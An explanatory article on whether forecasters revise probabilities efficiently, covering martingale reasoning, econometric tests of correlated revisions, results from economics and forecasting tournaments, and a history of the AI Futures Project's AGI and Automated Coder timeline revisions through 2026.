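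Carlsmith mainly discusses changes that the martingale property does forbid. Many people became much more worried about catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. That is reasonable if the model was better than they had expected. But Carlsmith had expected rapid progress and still felt more worried when he saw it. He argues that forecasters who expect to be alarmed later should already be alarmed.

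In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it is not, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Someone who says 10% because the danger still feels remote has not accounted for how they will probably react to GPT-6. Someone who says 42% still has an 80% chance of raising their estimate, but only by 8 points, and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32 points.

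The same reasoning applies to milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance and thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's models will stay on trend. If seeing them do so would raise the forecast to 40%, today's forecast should already be at least 28% (0.7 × 40%).

According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. If someone at 1% had a 20% chance of one day reaching 10%, their probability should already be at least 2% (20% of 10%). Repeated swings are limited in a similar way. One of Carlsmith's commenters calculates that a forecaster at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of reaching 30%, and one at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of rising and falling like this ten times is therefore below half a percent.

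Carlsmith applied this reasoning to his own forecasts. In 2021, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the advanced systems which might cause one would exist by then. Together, these implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed, but he realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that when they arrived. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have had less than a 50% chance of making such a large increase, but he thinks his old figure may have been wrong. If so, he says, it is better to correct it at once than to stay near it for consistency.

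People can coherently think that they will probably become more worried about something they consider unlikely. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. Someone who thinks that human-level AI is likely and carries a small risk of disaster may be in the same position. But if the passengers raise their estimate to 50% when they see no sign, either their earlier figures were wrong or they have learned something else.

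The argument also assumes that the later reaction will be well founded. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying, who will feel on the plane that a crash is likely but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He generally trusts his future self on AI, who will have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call.

### Trends in other people's revisions

Carlsmith's rule concerns what people expect of themselves, but some readers apply a version of it to others. When they see someone's probability rise gradually for years, they tell that person to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives a case in which this is bad advice. Someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to prevent it, which could happen at any time. Each year without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more probable, and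 a convincing solution would make it much less probable. The gradual rise reflects the chance of a solution, which jumping to the end of the trend would ignore. A jump does make sense for someone who had one specific reason to think that dangerous AI was impossible and has seen that reason disproved.

A commenter on the post adds that the right correction may be in the opposite direction. Suppose a person hears one acquaintance after another say they now believe a claim, and becomes more confident each time. If the acquaintances all rely on the same evidence, the person has been double counting it. Their probability may already be too high, and extrapolating the trend would make the mistake worse.

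A forecast that has risen from 30% to 45% to 60% may therefore be too high because the forecaster counted the same evidence twice, or too low because the forecaster reacted too little to new evidence. If the forecaster was watching for a stall that didn't happen, 60% is right.

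## How is correlation between revisions measured, and what has been found?

Economists developed most of the tests for predictable revisions using forecasts of growth, inflation and commodity markets, where the outcome is usually known within a year or two. The outcomes for the larger AI milestones are not yet known, so the most useful tests for them are those that don't require a known outcome.

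### Regressing one revision on the last

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor the final error. The usual test is a regression:

revisionₜ = α + β × revisionₜ₋₁ + error

Weak efficiency implies that the slope, β, is zero. If β is 0.3 and α is zero, a forecaster who has just raised a probability by 10 points will raise it by another 3 points next time, on average. If β is negative, the forecaster tends to take back part of each revision.

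Three successive forecasts of the same event produce one pair of revisions, and the test needs many pairs at roughly equal intervals. The forecaster with median dates of 2033, 2032, 2030, 2030 and 2029 has made four revisions (−1, −2, 0 and −1 years), which form only three pairs. Fitting the regression to them gives β = −0.5, but fixing α at zero gives β = +0.4, because the general movement towards earlier dates then counts as correlation. Neither figure means much with so few pairs. The first has a standard error of 0.87, which is itself poorly estimated.

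Short sequences also bias the result. If a researcher takes four uncorrelated revisions and subtracts their average from each, the usual estimate of their autocorrelation has an expected value of −0.25 rather than zero, because the deviations must sum to zero. The regression is more reliable on probabilities than on median dates, which can drift even for a perfect forecaster.

### Comparing revisions with outcomes

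Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, instead test whether revisions predict the errors that remain after them:

outcome − forecastₜ = c + K × revisionₜ + error

If K is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecaster revised too little. If K is negative, the forecaster revised too much.

The two regressions are closely related. Suppose a forecaster always closes 70% of the gap between the published forecast and the one the evidence supports. When the gap is 10 points, the forecaster moves 7 and leaves 3, so K is 3/7, or 0.43. If no further news arrives, the next revision closes 70% of the remaining 3 points. That is 2.1 points, or 0.3 times the previous revision, so β is 0.3. In general, a forecaster who closes a share g of the gap has K = (1 − g)/g and β = 1 − g.

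Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied their test to professional forecasters and other groups, in the United States and elsewhere. They found widespread evidence of what they call information rigidities, meaning that forecasts reflect news late or only in part.

Their regression requires outcomes, whereas Nordhaus's uses the next forecast. Applying theirs only to AI milestones that have already arrived would distort the result. The outcome would always be 100%, so every error would have the same sign, and a forecast that was raised would have a smaller error than one that was lowered from the same starting point.

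### Pooling forecasts of different events

Few forecasters revise their forecast of a single event often enough for a useful test. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) therefore proposed pooling revisions from several events and estimating one β for all of them.

An AI forecaster who publishes every quarter for four years produces 16 forecasts of a milestone, which give 15 revisions and 14 pairs of consecutive revisions. A researcher needs about 85 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 pairs for a correlation of 0.1. Six milestones would provide 84 pairs, which looks like enough to detect a correlation of 0.3.

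But those pairs are not independent if the same news moves all six forecasts. Suppose revisions made on the same day correlate at 0.8 across milestones. The test depends on the product of each revision and the one before it, and these products correlate at about 0.64 (0.8²). By the formula for the effective number, the six milestones are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and the 84 pairs to about 20. Researchers can allow for this by grouping revisions made at the same time when they calculate standard errors, but they can't recover the missing information.

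Clements also considers forecasters who think errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Someone who fears being caught unprepared might publish a date earlier than they really expect, by a margin that shrinks as they become more certain. Their published date would then drift later, and this drift is predictable even though they have used all the available information.

### Excess movement

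A forecaster who keeps learning about an event should gradually become more certain of the answer. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. For one revision from p to q, it is

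(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A good forecaster's next probability, q, equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, as does its total over any number of revisions.

Take a forecaster who gives a milestone probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Revision | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
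| 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Excess movement is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Revisions that start at 50% always contribute zero, so the test can't detect mistakes in them.

The total of −0.06 is no evidence that this forecaster underreacted, because even a perfect forecaster's total varies from one event to the next. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and stays there, so total movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so total movement is 5/16. Uncertainty falls by 3/16 either way, so excess movement is −1/8 half the time and +1/8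 otherwise.

A single sequence of forecasts can count against a forecaster only if it swings a lot. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a good forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points each. There is no matching lower limit, since a good forecast can move towards certainty in tiny steps.

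Their main test therefore averages excess movement over many revisions and compares the average with its standard error. Their simulations suggest using the test only when the squared movements add up to at least 3, which takes 75 revisions of 20 percentage points or 1,200 revisions of 5. Results are easier to compare as the ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty, where 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

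Since the equation holds between any two dates, researchers can use the test on events that have not yet resolved, which include most AI milestones. The difference is more useful than the ratio for these events, because uncertainty may hardly have fallen and dividing by a number near zero gives erratic results. Without outcomes, though, the test checks only whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, so someone who is far too optimistic about every milestone can pass it.

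The test also requires the forecaster to publish a probability distribution, not just a single date. Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement in an expected date is suspicious in itself, because the forecaster may have seen a small chance of a huge surprise in the other direction. On average, though, the squared movement in the mean date should equal the fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution. If the mean date typically moves by three years, the variance should typically fall by nine, for instance from 100 to 91, which lowers the standard deviation only from 10 years to about 9.5.

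Random noise in the reported probabilities makes movement look excessive. If the noise has variance σ², it adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each revision. Augenblick and Rabin found that realistic amounts of noise changed their results little, but the forecasts in their simulations also moved a lot in response to real news. AI forecasts often change slowly, so noise can make up a larger share of their movement. If news typically moves a probability by 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured movement will be three times what the news alone would produce.

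### Which errors each test detects

Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults and counted how often different tests detected those faults. The table gives the results for batches of 100 sequences, each made by a forecaster who received up to 100 pieces of news. The regression in the last column uses one earlier revision and adjusts for probabilities moving less near 0% or 100%.

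| Simulated fault | Caught by excess-movement test | Caught by regression on the last revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gives news too little weight | 63% | 14% |
| Gives news too much weight | 62% | 14% |
| Gives the previous forecast too little weight | 70% | 24% |
| Gives the previous forecast too much weight | 100% | 87% |
| Starts from the wrong probability | 6% | 6% |

The regression was poor at detecting the first fault because these forecasters permanently underweighted each piece of news, so a small revision did little to predict the next one. It is better at detecting a delayed response, or an overreaction that the forecaster corrects at the next opportunity. A forecaster can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Researchers also need to use the version of the regression that allows for revisions of varying size. In one set of simulations, the ordinary correlation test wrongly rejected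 perfect forecasters 67% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

### Tests for whole distributions

In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine propose two checks for forecasters who publish a full distribution of dates. Both use the probability that the milestone arrives before one fixed date. First, earlier probabilities should not predict later changes, so every coefficient in a regression of the changes on earlier probabilities should be zero. Second, the squared changes should add up, on average, to π(1 − π) by the time the outcome is known, where π is the starting probability. This average is 0.25 if the fixed date is the forecaster's first median, and 0.19 if the forecaster initially gave a 25% or 75% chance of arrival before that date.

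For an unresolved milestone, a researcher can add the squared changes in probability so far to the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a forecaster's first median is 2033, and later forecasts put the probability of arrival before then at 58%, then 55%, then 66%. The squared changes add up to 0.019 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.224, for a sum of 0.243. Across many milestones, such sums should average 0.25. In Foster and Stine's experience, forecasts more often move too much than too little.

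The running total of squared changes also shows when information arrived. Foster and Stine simulated forecasting a series' position at step 40, and the correct probability hardly moved until about step 25. A long flat stretch in an AI forecast may similarly mean that little relevant news arrived, not that the forecaster was inattentive.

A researcher can track one forecaster's probabilities that a milestone will be reached by several dates, such as 2030, 2033 and 2040, to see how different parts of the distribution change. These probabilities are highly correlated, so they count as one sequence rather than as separate tests.

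### Results from economics

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between successive revisions. An oil shock can affect many such forecasts at once, so the 51 results were probably not independent, but they left little doubt that the correlation was positive. Three years earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had examined about 1,200 revisions that four major forecasters and their consensus made between 1978 and 1982. They too concluded that forecasters were slow to process news.

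Later results are more mixed. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected estimates of β from several studies.

| Forecasts | What they forecast | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Institute of Economic and Social Research | GDP | −0.41 |
| UK National Institute of Economic and Social Research | Inflation | −0.23 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Corn crop | 0.40 |
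| US Department of Agriculture | Soybean crop | 0.21 |
| Consensus Economics, individual panellists, G7 countries | GDP | 0.09 |
| Consensus Economics, individual panellists, G7 countries | Inflation | −0.04 |
| Consensus Economics, panel forecasts, 12 countries | GDP | 0.31 |
| Consensus Economics, panel forecasts, 12 countries | Inflation | 0.16 |

Franses and colleagues suspect that many of these studies used standard errors that were too small and so found significant correlations too often. They also warn against inferring a cause from the sign of β. A negative value, which economists often take to mean that forecasters overreact and then correct themselves, can also arise without any overreaction to news. For example, β will be −0.5 if a forecaster ignores all models and relies on intuition that varies randomly from one forecast to the next. A positive value can arise either because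 forecasters play down current news or because they exaggerate the importance of older news.

In Consensus Economics' regular surveys of professional forecasters in each country, individual panellists' revisions were almost uncorrelated, while revisions to the combined forecasts were clearly correlated. These findings come from two studies that covered different countries, and probably different years. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that some of the correlation appears only when the forecasts are averaged.

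### How a panel can underreact when its members overreact

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to both individual forecasts and their average. Individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, but the average forecast underreacted. Bordalo and colleagues explain this by proposing that panel members have different information and each gives their own too much weight.

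Suppose a panel's combined evidence supports moving a date 10 months earlier. Each member sees only part of that evidence, which suggests to them a shift of 10 months plus or minus an error of their own. If real shifts and personal errors are usually about the same size, each member should move the date half as far as their own evidence suggests. If members overreact and move it 70% as far, a member whose evidence suggests 20 months moves the date by 14 months instead of the correct 10.

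The personal errors cancel out across a large panel, so the members' evidence suggests a shift of ten months on average. The average forecast moves by 70% of that, or seven months, which is three months too little, even though every member moves too far given what they know. In the regression of errors on revisions, K is about −0.29 for the members and +0.43 for their average.

If the members had reacted correctly, the average would have moved only five months and K would have been 1. An average that moves too little is therefore not evidence that individual forecasters revise too little. Each of them is right to be cautious about evidence that might be misleading, but the average of all their evidence is much more reliable and justifies a larger revision.

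### How noise and averaging create false correlation

Several features of published forecasts can make revisions look correlated when nobody has mishandled any news. The simplest is noise in individual judgements. If one forecast is too high by chance, the revision that produced it is too large and the next one tends to undo it. Suppose again that news between forecasts has variance v² and fresh noise in each has variance s². The correlation between successive revisions is then

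−s² / (v² + 2s²)

The correlation is −1/2 if there is no news, −1/3 if news and noise are typically the same size, and −1/11 if news is typically three times as large as noise. Under the same assumptions, an older forecast should get a weight equal to the correlation without its minus sign, because expecting a third of the last revision to reverse is the same as giving the older forecast a weight of one third.

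Stale forecasts have the opposite effect. Suppose that all members of a panel say 40%, and then news arrives that supports 60%. Each member moves from 40% to 60% in one step on the day they next look at the question. If half of the members do this in the first month, half of the rest in the second, and so on, the average rises to 50%, 55% and then 57.5%. These rises of 10, 5 and 2.5 points look like a clear case of slow learning.

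The average can also move when no individual changes their mind. Scott Alexander suggested this might be why a Metaculus forecast about a war fell steadily. In his example, many people say 80%, events quickly show that 10% is more accurate, and each day a few newcomers say 10%. Suppose 100 people have said 80% and ten newcomers arrive each day.

| Days since the news | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
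| Average forecast | 80% | 74% | 68% | 64% | 60% | 57% |

A single piece of news makes the average fall every day. An unweighted median would instead stay at 80% until the newcomers outnumbered the original members, then drop to 10% on the eleventh day. Metaculus publishes a median with an updating rule that Alexander considered slightly better than his simple example, but not good enough to remove the problem.

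Random changes in membership affect surveys more when each wave questions new people. If respondents' dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average of 50 respondents has a standard error of about two years, and the difference between two such waves has a standard error of about three years. A sample with unusually early dates tends to produce a shift towards earlier dates and then a shift back. This creates a negative correlation between successive revisions, as noisy judgements do.

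Averaging a forecast over time can also create correlation between its revisions. If a forecast changes daily and the daily changes are uncorrelated, successive changes in its monthly average still have a correlation of about 0.25, because a change late in one month shows up mostly in the next month's average. A researcher can avoid this by using the forecast from one fixed day each month.

Several of these effects can occur at once and cancel each other out. A panel's revisions may show zero measured correlation because the forecasters are good, or because noise happens to offset stale forecasts. Individual records with the date of each update are much more informative than a published average.

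### Geopolitical tournaments

Augenblick and Rabin analyzed individual records for 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 political events in a tournament between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts showed 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted when outcomes were included, and 32% more when outcomes were left out, as they would have to be for unresolved AI milestones. About 64% of the forecasters showed some excess movement.

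Forecasters who showed excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show it in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. Noise in reporting could explain the overall result only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. They add that if people's actual opinions fluctuate that much at random, the test correctly counts those fluctuations as excess movement.

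They tested two other sources for comparison. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, but only about 1% too much when very small trades were excluded. Estimates from the baseball website Fangraphs, which calculates each team's chance of winning after every play, moved about 7% too little, possibly because they relied on results from the previous ten years and the game may have changed. A model's forecasts can therefore fail the test even when no person is reluctant to revise them.

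Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how revisions relate to skill in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a four-year tournament. They analysed 515 people who forecast on 481 questions. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points per update. Elite participants, whom the project called superforecasters, made about five forecasts per question and changed the probability by 11 points per update.

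People who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate. Their average score was 0.29 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent updates. People who made small updates had less to correct because their first forecasts were better. Those who updated often started no better than others but improved more as the questions went on.

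Small updates could also have been a sign of underreaction, so Atanasov and colleagues calculated how accuracy would have changed if everyone's updates had been larger or smaller by a fixed percentage. Making all updates 20–30% larger would have improved the accuracy of final forecasts by only about 0.3%, while making them smaller would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones. By this measure, most people underreacted slightly. Good forecasters make small updates because their previous forecasts were already good, so making small updates would not help someone whose first forecast was poor.

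Yet when Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, forecasts moved too much on average, and only people who made small updates passed. Both results can be right, because the calculation depended only on where forecasts ended up, while the excess-movement test counts every change along the way. A forecast that goes from 40% to 60%, back to 45% and then to 65% has moved back and forth a lot, but it may still have ended too low. This result does not independently confirm Augenblick and Rabin's 20%, because their data came largely from the same tournament.

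### Metaculus

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* measured the correlation between one day's change and the next in community forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A forecast that rose one day usually fell slightly the next, whereas Alexander's puzzle had suggested that changes would tend to continue. The paper attributed the reversals to noise, which fits the finding that they were stronger on questions with fewer predictions.

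On the questions with the most predictions, revisions tended slightly to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. The author estimated this by eye from a chart and doubted that the effect was real. Over two days, it disappeared or turned into a slight reversal. Even if the figure is right, a rise of 5 points would predict a further rise of only half a point. Stale forecasts and late arrivals could produce a correlation of that size without any individual being slow to react.

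Daily data are also a poor guide to long-range AI questions. If forecasters take six months to absorb an important result, noise can easily hide the tiny response on any single day. Comparing changes over several months would be a better test, but each question would then supply far fewer pairs of changes.

### Why forecasters might revise too slowly

Nordhaus and Durlauf's results point to two causes of positive correlation. One is that forecasters need time to process news, since they may not see at once what an event implies or may wait for more data to confirm it. The other is that they are reluctant to look inconsistent. Forecasters in the data seemed to avoid large, rapid changes. For example, a forecaster whose private estimate moves from 30% to 60% might publish 40%, then 50%, then 60%. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its dates steady.

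Forecasters may revise gradually because they are slow to process news or because they are worried about appearances. The published sequence looks the same either way, so regressions on revisions can't separate the two explanations. Private forecasts could, because they would lag as much as the public ones if forecasters are slow to process news, but would jump first, with the public ones following gradually, if forecasters are worried about appearances.

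A forecaster's own model can serve a similar purpose. Franses and colleagues recommend reconstructing what a model would have forecast at each date and treating the difference from the published forecast as the forecaster's judgement. A researcher can then check whether that judgement consistently weakens the response to new data. Some AI forecasters publish both figures, as Brendan Halstead did for Automated Coder. A single pair shows only that he was more cautious than his model. A gap that widened each time new data moved the model, then closed over the following updates, would be evidence that his judgement was slowing the revisions.

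## How have forecasts of AI milestones been revised?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have dated and explained many of their past forecasts, so readers can see the reasons for individual revisions. Lifland set out both of their histories of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

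The two tables list only forecasts that changed the median date. For April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, and the last rows apply that shift to the January dates.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
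| November 2020 | 2030 | Different event |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None given |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Colleagues' argument, perhaps new data |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | New data |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Followed the group's new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | New data, changed model inputs |

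| Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to another forecaster's view |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | New data |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably new data and another forecaster's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | At least partly other people's views |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early version of a model, new data |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Model results |
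| July 2025 | 2033 | Model corrections, new data |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Followed the new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | New data, changed model inputs |

### What lay behind the revisions

Forecasters gave new data about AI progress as their only reason for two of these 18 revisions. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two sets of test questions for language models. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The other 16 revisions have mixed reasons or none on record. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his date in January 2024 and again in mid-2024.

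Kokotajlo's 40-year move between 2018 and November 2020 is the least reliable part of the record. Lifland guessed the first two medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040. The third comes from a statement about a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. That point could come before or after AGI. Later entries rest on forecasts of other events, including the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Rounding adds smaller errors. Lifland plots a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so his own change from "2035" to "January 2035" looks like a six-month revision, though he may not have changed his mind.

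Some of the revisions are connected. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 and Lifland's moved from 2035 to 2031, which narrowed the gap from eight years to three. Lifland moved earlier largely because the model he was helping to build gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved later mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the same project. The same body of work therefore moved both dates closer together, and treating the narrower gap as two independent confirmations of a date around 2030 would count that work twice. The reason a forecaster gives for a revision can also differ from the information that caused it. Kokotajlo added that he probably found the argument persuasive because a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped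 his intuitions.

Changes to the model explain much of Lifland's postponement later in 2025. In April 2025, two versions of the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for Superhuman Coder, a milestone slightly harder than Automated Coder. In January 2026, Lifland put Automated Coder in early 2032, about a year and a half later than the new model did, implying that the model's date was around mid-2030. The new model's date was therefore two or three years later than the old model's, even though the milestone was slightly easier. Forecasters who had never relied on the old model had little reason to move their own dates by that much.

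Newspapers made the postponement look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* says that several articles compared the group's old modal year, the single most likely year, with the new model's output or a new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

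### Automated Coder in 2026

The group's 2026 forecasts of Automated Coder are easier to compare because the milestone's name stayed the same and the updates came three to four and a half months apart. The August medians come from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
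| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts stayed about two years apart throughout. Their dates move together because they follow the same news and use the same model, but their lasting disagreements keep the dates apart. When a commenter pointed out in August that their AGI forecasts were not converging either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

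In its April revision, the AI Futures Project added results for three recent AI models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon measure. Both changes suggested that the time horizon was growing faster. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks that he assumed an Automated Coder would need to complete with an 80% success rate, from three years of a person's work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by just over six months, roughly a third of the change in his median. The group's full model lets the doublings speed up, so the actual effect was probably smaller. Opus 4.6 therefore brought his date forward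 twice, once by supporting a faster trend and once by leading him to lower the requirement. He was right to count it twice only if working with the model had taught him something that its measured time horizon didn't capture.

In August the group changed its method, because the time horizon had proved a poor guide to when an Automated Coder would arrive. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. With these inputs, (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That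 is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The table changes one of his inputs at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

| Input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three medians | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
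| Required uplift of 32, from the group's full model | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo chose five months rather than 3.6 partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. In this simple model, that deference alone delays the milestone by six months. The estimate of present uplift matters even more. METR thought its study underestimated uplift because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and it suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimated uplift. Using one estimate rather than the other moves the date by about 20 months without any new event.

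In August, a more formal extrapolation of company revenue than before gave Kokotajlo much the same date as the time horizon and uplift did, but this partly refined a consideration that earlier forecasts already included. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had projected that AI companies' revenue, starting from about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group said then that it gave this method some weight in its final forecasts.

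Kokotajlo also checked his dates against *AI 2027*, and the result of that check also changed between updates. In April the group judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70–90%. Some of the increase may be real, but between assessments the group also dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmark results in mid-2025, and began to grade AI's contribution inside companies separately from its contribution outside them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his uplift figures.

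The August forecasts were also the first to state the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this and others had not thought much about it, so even they may not know how much of the change since April came from making the assumption explicit. Kokotajlo's median moved by seven or eight months and Lifland's by about half a year, which the group described as a slight change.

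### Superhuman AI Researcher

The November 2026 revision was much larger and concerned a different milestone. Lifland and colleagues define Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's earlier median was around 2030, according to a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, so Lifland's median had moved about three years earlier in less than three months.

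New data were the main reason for the revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. METR's report also alarmed many other people who work on AI safety, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

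They then made several forecasts from it. The group's existing model produces many simulated futures, and they kept only those that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration. The median arrival date in these was February 2027. Also requiring that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments. Another extended the uplift that staff report, and a third used Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. These methods use different mathematics, but much of their data comes from one company.

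The authors published quickly because they thought the conclusion was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main result. Some of the changes in the next revision will therefore probably be corrections.

Lifland's judgement of his own record also needed revising. In August he looked back at his April 2025 forecast. The old model had put Superhuman Coder in December 2028, but he distrusted it and published 2030. He thought 2030 now looked more accurate and used this as a reason to keep adding some time to the model's dates. Three months later he expected AI that could do all of a company's research, including coding, in 2027. If that forecast is right, the old model's December 2028 date was closer than his 2030.

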